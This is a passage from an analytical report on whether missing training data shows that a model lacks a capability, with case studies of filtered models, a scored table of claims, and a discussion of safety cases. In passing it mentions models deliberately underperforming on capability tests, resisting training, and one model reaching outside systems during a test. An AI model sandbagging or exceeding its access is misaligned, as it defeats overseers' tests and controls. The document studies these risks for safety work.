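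Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, conceded from the start that other people could restore what the company had left out. Fortune (2022) described the new version as making sexual content harder to generate, and attributed this to the cleaned-up training data. When some users were angry about the restriction, Mostaque pointed out that they could fine-tune the model on such material themselves, according to The Decoder.

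Mostaque also cited child protection, saying that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. Image models combine concepts they learned separately, so removing illegal images is not enough, and a developer also has to exclude either lawful sexual content or lawful pictures of children.

Users later shared modified versions without the restriction, as Mostaque had said they could. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the missing images that nobody could give Stable Diffusion 2.0 the capability. No one has tested whether the released version lacked it completely. The complaints suggest that it had become much worse at such images, but they don't show what a serious attempt at elicitation would produce, and a detector that checks billions of pictures will miss some.

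The same release led to a mistaken argument about artists. Many users had been prompting for images in the style of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, which stopped working in version 2.0. Some concluded that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. Creative Bloq quotes a user who complained that most of the high-quality images were gone and that the model "can't create something it has never seen before". The quoted words are almost identical to line 2 of the argument from missing data.

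Emad Mostaque of Stability AI said that the company had not filtered artists out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The change in results came from how the new version encoded and retrieved data. It had a new text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, so an artist's name could stop working in prompts even if the artist's pictures were still in the training data. PaLM had a similar problem when researchers asked for "French" but the training data mostly used "Français".

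If Mostaque was right, the users' argument had a false premise. They had seen the model fail and assumed that the data was missing, when the prompt was at least part of the problem. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that people were getting "fantastic results" within days, after learning new ways to prompt.

That announcement introduced version 2.1, which came out about two weeks after 2.0 and made many of the old prompts work again. Stability AI attributed the differences to more data, more training and less restrictive filtering. Because it changed all three at once, the improvement doesn't show how much the strict filter had harmed version 2.0.

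### gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters built for GPT-4o to catch text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. Outsiders can run and modify gpt-oss, but they can't check what the filters missed because OpenAI hasn't published the training data, which contains trillions of tokens.

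OpenAI didn't rely on the filter when it decided to release the models. Wallace and colleagues at the company write that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. They call it a "key flaw" that this method tests only the released version, since a determined attacker can modify the model. They therefore measured how capable the larger gpt-oss model could become in biology and cybersecurity if someone modified it to cause harm. They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

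The modified model did much better than the released one on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and also because it had become more capable. The released model had scored zero on one test because it refused to answer. Someone who knew about the filter but not the refusals might have taken that zero as proof that the model lacked the knowledge.

Even after modification, gpt-oss did worse on most of OpenAI's tests than o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.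 They didn't modify the other open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative risk.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training. OpenAI's o4-mini had about the same general ability but had trained without that reduction, so they expected o4-mini to do better on biology. The two models did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the reduction "did not have a substantial effect".

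Halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it, so this result doesn't show that filtering fails, though people could easily read it that way. If accuracy in biology rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in examples, as it did for rare things in pictures, halving the data should lower accuracy only about a third as much as cutting it to a tenth. The comparison also can't show what the weapons filter did, because o4-mini may have had a similar one. The two models differed in other ways that could have hidden a small loss in accuracy.

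OpenAI described the filter as a way to improve safety and did not claim that it left gpt-oss unable to help with biological weapons. That claim is untested, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the filter. The tests of the modified model don't settle whether someone could make gpt-oss able to help with such weapons, but they show that the released model's scores were not an upper limit. OpenAI based its conclusion that the release added little risk on those tests, not on the missing data.

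### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a much larger filtered model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cybersecurity from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

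On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the filtered model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failures, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. K3.1 Pro also did better than the model it replaced.

This comparison uses a far larger model than any published filtering experiment. K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. But the unfiltered version was only "similar", so other differences may have affected the result. Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison, even with the model's parameters, because the test is internal.

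The result fits the idea that filtering works better on arbitrary facts than on skills a model can derive. The details of a known vulnerability are close to arbitrary, but finding a new one depends heavily on understanding what a program does. Moonshot deliberately kept the coding data that teaches this understanding, which would be hard to remove without making the model a worse programmer.

Moonshot claimed only that filtering had reduced the model's hacking ability, and its numbers support that. Anyone who argued that K3.1 Pro can't hack because the data was missing would be wrong. If Moonshot's account of what it removed is accurate, the mistake would be inferring inability from missing data. But if a lot of cybersecurity text slipped through the filter, the data wasn't missing in the first place, and only Moonshot can search the data to find out.

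Moonshot planned to publish the parameters by 4 November 2026, after which anyone could modify the model. Its test of the released version doesn't show how hard the filtering would be to undo. But an attacker may have little need to undo it, because the model scored 81% as released.

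## How often the argument has been wrong

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the argument from missing data has been wrong. Existing collections cover failures and predictions of every kind, and none separates out the claims that rested on missing data. The only available count therefore comes from the cases already described. Thirteen claims meet the rule for inclusion. Eight of them have been tested against later evidence, and six of those were wrong.

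### Collections of failures and predictions

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, used an AI model to pick out 14,648 papers on the limits of language models from about 250,000 that appeared between 2022 and early 2025. They grouped these papers by topic, such as reasoning, hallucination or security. The reasoning group could include failures blamed on the training data, the model's design or the prompt, so the totals don't show how often researchers blamed missing data, let alone how often they were right. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorts the limitations that language-processing researchers report in their own work. One category, found in about 2% of papers, combines problems caused by cutoff dates with problems caused by changes in how people use language.

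Researchers seldom check whether a limit still holds for newer models. Of the 40 studies Iacono (2026) examined in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, only three had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the true share could differ.

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried them. The newer version got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It also got 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. According to the blog post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 then answered all 15 correctly.

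Some readers suspected that OpenAI's training data now included Marcus's prompts. One reader replied that the web posts paired those prompts with GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying the posts wouldn't have helped. Alexander had also tried a similar prompt of his own in each case.

However, these failures don't belong in the count, because Marcus didn't attribute them to missing data. He thought GPT-2 had learned remarkably little from an enormous amount of text, and took this as a sign that language models needed a different design.

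The more formal retests have the same problem. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reran eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, this time including a much larger model. Performance recovered on six tasks, rose steadily with size on one and kept falling on four. The paper suggested that medium-sized models had learned to do an easier, misleading task instead of the intended one, an explanation that has little to do with missing data. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that large models still did worse than small ones on three of the six tasks where performance recovered.

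*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) comes closest to isolating an effect of the training data. It compares common and rare versions of the same task, such as a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. OpenAI's o1 still sometimes did better on the common versions, but the difference was smaller than for earlier models. The comparison doesn't cover tasks that are missing from the training data altogether.

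### Thirteen claims

The table includes only claims that a model couldn't do something because its training data was missing something. A claim's type is "fact" if it was about an arbitrary fact and "skill" if it was about a derivable skill, whether or not the claim proved right. For example, predicting how mutations affect viral proteins counts as a skill because a model might have derived it from other proteins, although Evo 2 did not.

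| Claim | Type | Did anyone verify the gap? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bender and Koller: a model trained only on text can't add three and five | Skill | Yes, GPT-3 learned only from text | False inference |
| Bender and Koller: such a model can't learn meaning | Skill | Yes, for the same reason | Untested |
| LeCun: no text explains that objects move with a table, so language models can't learn it | Skill | No | Wrong, but premise or inference unclear |
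| LeCun: text holds too little information to produce a world model | Skill | No, current models also learn from images | Untested |
| Popular explanation: ChatGPT can't draw a full wine glass because it never saw one | Skill | No | Untested |
| Kambhampati: language models can't solve planning problems unlike those in their data | Skill | No search, but random names make the gap very likely | False inference |
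| Chollet: language models will fail at puzzles missing from their data | Skill | No search, but the scoring puzzles were off the public web | False inference |
| Misra: language models can't produce new mathematics | Skill | No search, but some proofs were almost certainly new | False inference |
| Misra: a model trained on physics from before 1915 can't find general relativity | Skill | No, nobody has run a clean test | Untested |
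| Arc Institute: Evo 2 gives no useful answers about the excluded pathogens | Skill | Partly, through the developers' tests for the excluded viruses | Upheld for the released model |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues: GPT-4o can't recall economic figures from after its cutoff | Fact | No search, only OpenAI's stated cutoff | Upheld |
| Gagliano: Getty's generator can't draw Donald Trump | Fact | No | Untested |
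| Stable Diffusion users: version 2.0 can't copy artists whose work is gone from its data | Fact | No, and the company said it had not filtered out artists | False premise |

The first row scores Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic. They made it in addition to their proof about meaning, which, as *The Dangers of Underclaiming* notes, does not by itself predict how a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language.

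The table leaves out several earlier cases because nobody in them argued that a model lacked a capability because its training data was missing. They include GPT-2's French, Kevin Weil's announcement about the Erdős problems, and the filtering of ESM3-open, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Type | False premise | False inference | Wrong, unclear which | Upheld | Untested | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
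| Arbitrary facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Derivable skills | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Propensities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The argument was wrong for six of the eight tested claims, or 75% (exact 95% interval 35% to 97%). If the five untested claims are all counted as right, it was wrong for six of thirteen, or 46% (interval 19% to 75%), which is the minimum for these thirteen. If all five turned out to be wrong, the share would be 85%.

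With so few cases, some scoring decisions change the result considerably. Kambhampati and Chollet were right about the models available when they wrote, but their claims are scored as wrong because they were about language models in general. If their claims were scored only against those earlier models, the argument would be wrong in four cases out of eight. The case of the missing artists depends on the word of Stability AI's founder, and excluding that case would leave the argument wrong in five cases out of seven.

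Five of the six tested claims about skills were wrong, compared with one of the two about facts. The incorrect claim about a fact failed because the material was apparently still in the training data, so the table contains no case of a model producing an arbitrary fact that was missing from its data. Two claims about facts are far too few to establish a difference between skills and facts, but learning theory predicts one.

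These totals exclude laboratory findings where nobody had made the argument, but those findings fit the same pattern. Models whose training data really lacked later history or hazardous biology couldn't recall it, while the results for skills were mixed. For propensities, the only evidence comes from experiments, such as those in which models picked up hostility or a love of owls from data that showed neither.

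### Why the interval is too narrow

The 95% interval assumes that the eight tested claims are a random sample of all such claims. They aren't, because wrong predictions about AI usually make better stories than right ones. For example, nobody writes a paper about the common and correct assumption that a chatbot without a search tool doesn't know yesterday's football scores because its training data ended months ago.

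This could greatly change the estimated error rate. Suppose 40 claims were later tested and only ten were wrong. If each wrong claim had a 60% chance of becoming well known and each right one had a chance of about 7%, about six wrong claims and two right ones would become well known, as in the table. The true error rate would then be 25%, not 75%. Nobody knows the real chances, but a ninefold difference seems plausible when so many of the right claims are as unremarkable as the football scores example.

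Tests of AI have a similar bias. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that researchers are less likely to report failed attempts to use a language model than successful ones. Critics may therefore never hear about a model's failure to make a discovery, even though it supports their argument.

Other biases hide errors. Researchers often publish tests of old models, and readers can easily assume the results apply to current ones. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the work appeared online. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. They didn't rerun the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change. If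 some of those papers blamed missing data for a failure that newer models no longer show, the table is missing those errors too.

A score of "upheld" is also less certain than a score of "wrong", because positive results on well-designed tests are much more reliable than negative ones, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

Two results from 2026 show how hard it is to know which failures will last. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models tested in April solved none of 200 puzzles of a Sudoku variant called Snowflake. By October, three newer models almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, although these came from a different version of the puzzle generator. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five models on obscure programming languages with few existing programs. With each of five methods, the models solved no problems in most categories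 above the easiest level. A milder version of the argument, that scarce data limits models, may turn out to be right in this case, but the paper predicts that later models will do better.

The claims are not independent either. Ten people or groups made the thirteen claims, and Bender and Koller, LeCun, and Misra each made two. OpenAI's models also helped refute all five wrong claims about skills. The refutations of Kambhampati, Chollet and Misra depended largely on models trained to reason at length, so one technical advance may account for all three. Counting those three as a single event leaves four wrong out of six, with an interval from 22% to 96%.

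Finally, scores depend on the scorer. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu mentions that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a set of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven of his own main predictions for 2024 to be more or less right, with a possible exception for o3. Another scorer might classify several rows of the table differently, and changing two is enough to lower the result from 75% to 50%.

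### Were sceptics "quickly proven wrong"?

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that year after year sceptics said deep learning (the training of large neural networks) couldn't do something and were "quickly proven wrong". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* notes that he is an AI investor and so has a stake in the subject.

The table supports Aschenbrenner on the claims that later systems tested. All five of the critics' tested predictions about skills were wrong, and none lasted long. GPT-3 was already adding numbers when Bender and Koller presented their paper. LeCun's example of the table lasted until GPT-4, a little over a year at most. o1-preview solved about half of Kambhampati's disguised problems the year after he made his argument. Chollet's interview came six months before o3's result, and Misra's remarks came about three months before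 the first good counterexample in mathematics. Only the first two predictions had failed when Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, so the other three failures count as successful predictions by him.

This test favors finding failed predictions, though. LeCun's prediction about the table is one of Aschenbrenner's own examples, and people remember the others partly because they failed. This report's table also lists one more claim from each of three of these critics, and nobody has refuted those claims because nobody has tested them properly. "Quickly" also depends on the starting date. Chollet published his puzzles in 2019, and they went unbeaten for five years.

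Aschenbrenner was also talking about sceptics in general, whatever their reasons, and the wider record is less one-sided. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, the journalist Kelsey Piper agreed that models kept doing things sceptics had called impossible, but thought both sides were far too confident. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared experts' forecasts for 32 AI milestones with what had happened and judged the forecasts "just right" overall, which suggests that the experts had not consistently underestimated AI.

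Optimists have also claimed success too early. In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years an image generator would be able to follow complicated prompts, such as one for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. To win, he needed correct pictures for three of five prompts. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he claimed he had won after three months, but professional raters judged only one of the five correct. Traders on a prediction market later put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 62%, but the best generator got only two right. In June 2025 GPT-4o got all five.

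In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but disputed that image generators had mastered such prompts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes, he found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong, including one for a bear with three heads. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

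## What the argument is worth in a safety case

A developer that has filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data needs to know how much the filtering lowers the risk from that model. The argument from missing data was wrong in six of eight tested cases, but that record can't show this because the sample is small and over-represents famous mistakes. A safety case is more useful because the developer has to write down every step between the evidence and the conclusion, and reviewers can then look for the weakest one.

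### What goes into a safety case

Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds, such as whether the developer will publish the parameters. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

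*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby who can't walk (inability), may be in jail (control) or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

The argument from missing data is an inability argument, which makes it ambitious. Clymer and colleagues' version has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone publishes the parameters and removes every restriction. The developer has to establish six claims:

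1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has worked out how people or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a system would have to manage before it could carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks if the system has it.
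5. The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it during the period that the safety case covers.
6. The red team is nearly as good as real attackers, and as the AI system, at finding ways to cause harm.

Pretraining data does not appear in any of the six. A model trained on every published virology paper could satisfy them all if it was too weak to use those papers, and a model trained on perfectly filtered data would not if a week of fine-tuning restored the capability.

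The argument depends mostly on claims 3 and 4. One success proves that a system can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose a poor prompt or that the system deliberately underperformed. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a way to rule out these explanations, though Clymer and colleagues list several reasons it might fail. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the system may be able to do the task only by a method that the demonstrations don't show. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training.

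They therefore recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the task. If the margin is large, they consider an inability argument strong enough to justify deployment on its own. But they expect such arguments to stop working as AI improves, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

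### Where training data comes in

Buhl and colleagues treat training data mainly as part of a safety case's scope. In their sketch of a safety case, they list the model's training data (CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages) alongside its size and the computing power used to train it. They also mention data filtering as a safeguard that a developer might plan while building the model. But the evidence in the sketch consists of capability tests, red-team reports, expert advice and forecasts of later improvement, so a developer who filtered the data would still have to show that the model did badly on the tests.

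Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for hacking. They start from a specific danger, such as a model that lets someone without technical skills attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. They turn this into proxy tasks that require the model to find and exploit planted weaknesses. They set a pass mark by measuring what people at each skill level can do without help. The developer then has to show that the model scores below that mark even after a serious effort to elicit the capability.

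The template has no claim about pretraining data. Data matters in it mostly because it could defeat the argument. A government might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and fine-tune the model on better examples than the testers had. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later work, comes closer to the argument from missing data. It reviews 112 studies and classifies the claims that safety cases make. One type, called "knowledge-limited", is the claim that a model can't access or infer anything beyond its authorised or trained data. The paper's example is a system that "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base".

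This is very close to line 2 of the argument, and the word "deduce" makes it a strong claim. A developer can stop a system from retrieving a document by disconnecting it from the database, but it is much harder to stop the system from deducing what the document says. GPT-3.5, for example, identified Paris from a list of distances. Lee, Zhu and colleagues expect a developer to support such a claim with more than the data, either by inspecting the mechanism that is supposed to limit the model or by having testers try to defeat it. They also point out that developers discover what AI systems can do after training them, which is a good reason not to infer a model's limits from a description of its data.

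### What developers and regulators require

Developers' own policies also give capability tests more weight than facts about training data. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies and lists, as a shared element, the intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate what they can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Both rules depend on what the model can do, regardless of what it learned from. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test.

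Inability arguments are already out of date for some capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra therefore can't use facts about its training data to argue that it is unable to hack.

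OpenAI has since adopted the language of safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because making them as rigorous as those in aviation is difficult when each new level of capability brings surprises. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a process that includes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company's layers of protection are training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what they do. Data filtering isn't among them, though OpenAI has used it, including for gpt-oss.

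Regulators ask about training data mostly for reasons other than safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The official template asks for the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. Such a list might show that much of the text came from Wikipedia, but it can't show whether a virology paper on an obscure site got past a filter. The EU's code of practice for these models gives filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, but it doesn't require developers to prove that a topic is missing.

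California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but does not require them to document gaps in their data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company announced in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both the California law and the EU code.

### Three links

Line 2 of the argument is false as a general rule, so a developer can't simply copy the argument into a safety case. A more careful version has three links:

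- **The gap is real.** The hazardous material is missing from the data in every form that the model could learn from, including paraphrases and translations.
- **The capability cannot be derived.** The model can't work out what is missing from the material that remains.
- **Nothing supplies it later.** No further training, prompt, document or search tool gives the model what pretraining left out.

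Each step of the argument has failed in practice. GPT-2's supposedly English training data contained French, GPT-3 added numbers whose sums it had almost certainly never seen, and models trained on filtered data answered biology questions once researchers put the relevant abstracts in the prompt.

A developer's announcement that it removed a topic from the training data is evidence for only the first link in the argument. Even if the announcement is accurate, most of the argument still lacks support.

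### A worked example

Suppose a developer has filtered out material on a dangerous laboratory technique. Its experts think there is a 90% chance that the gap is real. If it is, they see an 80% chance that the model can't derive the technique. If that also holds, they see a 70% chance that nothing else has supplied it by the time of release. The numbers are invented, but each expresses a fair degree of confidence. The chance that all three links hold is

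0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

For simplicity, suppose the capability is absent only if all three links hold. The experts are fairly confident in each link, but their combined judgements leave the developer with about even odds that the capability is absent.

The developer then runs an elicitation test, and the model fails it. The test detects the capability in 90% of models that have it, but 5% of models that lack it also pass, perhaps because they guess well. Out of 1,000 models like this one, about 504 would lack the capability, and 479 of those would fail the test. The other 496 would have it, but about 50 of them would also fail. So 479 of the 529 models that fail, or about 91%, lack the capability.

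If the starting probability were 0.20 instead of 0.50, 190 of the 270 models that fail would lack the capability, so the same result would raise the probability to only 0.70. A developer might start from about 0.20 if it had done no filtering, or if it had filtered just as carefully but was worried about a derivable skill instead of an arbitrary fact. In the second case, if the chance that the model can't derive the skill is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the probabilities of the three links multiply to about 0.19.

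The quality of the test matters even more than the starting probability. The table gives the probability that a model lacks the capability, given that it failed a test, for tests of different quality that all have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Chance that the test detects the capability | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.23 |
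| 5% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The test in the last row is useless, because a model with the capability is as likely to fail it as a model without.

In the first row, filtering reduces the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from about 30% to 9%. That is a real benefit, but it falls far short of what a safety case for a catastrophic risk might need. For the capability to lead to disaster, someone would also have to want to cause harm, get access to the model and succeed. To meet Buhl and colleagues' example threshold of one in ten million per year, these conditions would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of nearly a million.

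The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI model may lack the capability even when a link has broken. For example, hazardous documents may get through the filter, but the AI model may be too small to learn much from them. If there is a 30% chance that the capability is missing when a link breaks, the starting probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.65.

The filter and the test may have the same blind spots, which would make the result look better than it should. If one group of experts writes both the list of topics to remove and the test questions, any method they haven't thought of will get past the filter and be missing from the test. The test would then be least likely to detect the capability where the filter had failed. A second test built by the same people would have the same weakness, so its result would add much less than the first.

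The calculation also covers only the model as released. An ordinary test can't detect a capability that somebody adds a year later. If the developer publishes the parameters and there is a 30% chance that someone then restores the capability, the 91% falls to about 63%.

Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim in a safety case a probability and using these to calculate the probability of the conclusion, as the example does. But their template states the standard for acceptable risk in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical standard. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which link in the argument deserves attention. In the example, a perfect audit of the data would raise the probability from its starting value of 0.50 to only 0.56. Raising the confidence that nothing supplies the capability later from 0.7 to 0.9 would instead bring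 it to 0.65.

### When finding nothing is evidence

If the saying "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" were always true, neither a failed test nor a search of the training data that found nothing would be evidence that a model lacks a capability. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) examines the saying in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, using the law of likelihood. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so.

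His main example is fossils. If finding a fossil halfway between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must count against it, at least a little. How much it counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Few animals leave fossils, and people have dug up few of those, so failing to find an intermediate is unsurprising even if the two species are related. The failure is therefore extremely weak evidence against a shared ancestor, even though finding the fossil can be strong evidence for one.

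Many capability tests have the same imbalance. Suppose a test detects a capability only 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. A model that has the capability is 20 times as likely to pass as one that lacks it, but a model that lacks it is only about 1.2 times as likely to fail as one that has it. Such a test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it's safe.

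Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A net with holes ten centimetres wide catches only fish longer than that, so its catch can't show whether the lake has smaller ones. Similarly, a multiple-choice test that a model refuses to answer can't show whether the model knows the answers, and an exact search in another language can't show whether the data states a fact in German.

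In a safety case, a model's failure on a test is incomplete evidence without an estimate of how often the test detects the capability in models that have it. A developer can estimate this by running the test on a model known to have the capability, or on several that have it to different degrees. Few published tests of missing data include such an estimate. TypewriterLM failed most questions even about its own period, so its failure on questions outside that period is weak evidence that it lacks that knowledge.

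### What would strengthen each link

The best evidence that a gap is real is the filter's measured error rate on real data. A developer can plant hazardous documents in the collection, in several languages and formats, and count how many the filter catches. It can also have experts read a random sample of what the filter let through, but a sample can easily miss rare material. If experts read 3,000 documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the rest are hazardous. In a collection of 400 million documents, that could still leave up to 400,000 hazardous ones. The audit also has to cover the data used after pretraining. In the chatbot version of Talkie, a model of the 1930s, that data reintroduced modern ideas.

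To show that a model can't derive the capability, a developer needs to compare it with an unfiltered model, ideally at several sizes. Testing several sizes would show whether the difference between filtered and unfiltered models grows or shrinks as models improve, which matters when applying the result to a larger model. Experts could also list the separate facts and skills that the task needs, since the argument is more convincing if several of them are arbitrary facts.

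The last link needs evidence of how much data, money and time it takes to restore the capability. That means giving a capable team the model, search tools, relevant documents and the means to fine-tune it, then reporting how much of each resource the team used. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for further training with more than 10% of the computation used in pretraining. For the models in the most thorough filtering experiment, a 10% buffer would be about 55 billion tokens, more than 180 times the 300 million that the researchers tried. The buffer is only an illustration, but it shows that even the best evidence falls far short of covering a determined and well-funded attacker.

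A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has an easier task, because it can refuse to fine-tune the model on hazardous material and can monitor what users ask. But if it relies on these measures, it is making a control argument, and the safety case also needs evidence that the servers are secure and the monitoring works.

### A lasting defence that outsiders can't check

Filtering training data is attractive because the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge are copied along with its parameters, whether a thief steals them or the developer publishes them. Clymer and colleagues' control arguments assume that nobody steals the parameters, because a thief would leave the developer's monitors and blocks behind. Filtering also takes little compute compared with the rest of training.

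Filtering might also keep inability arguments useful for longer. Clymer and colleagues expect these arguments to fail for very capable systems because general ability brings dangerous abilities with it. A model that is excellent at most things but knows little about one hazardous subject would be an exception. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering, which is a reason not to expect too much from filtering, though a subject that depends more on arbitrary facts may be easier to separate from general ability.

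Leaving data out of training may be worthwhile even if an attacker can eventually restore the missing knowledge. Restoring it takes suitable data, some expertise and time, and many people who might misuse a model lack at least one of these. To claim this benefit, the developer only has to show that restoring the capability is harder than getting it some other way, not that the capability is absent.

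The argument depends on a claim about private data that outsiders usually have to take on trust. Developers have commercial reasons to describe their filters favorably. They also have a legitimate reason to keep the details private, because an attacker could use a precise account of the removed data to work out what to put back.

A safety case can make this worse if it gives an unchecked assumption a formal appearance. Clymer and colleagues cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the inquiry found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. "The model never saw it" could become the same kind of assumption. To guard against this, Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent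 experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators consider both cases together, as in a trial.

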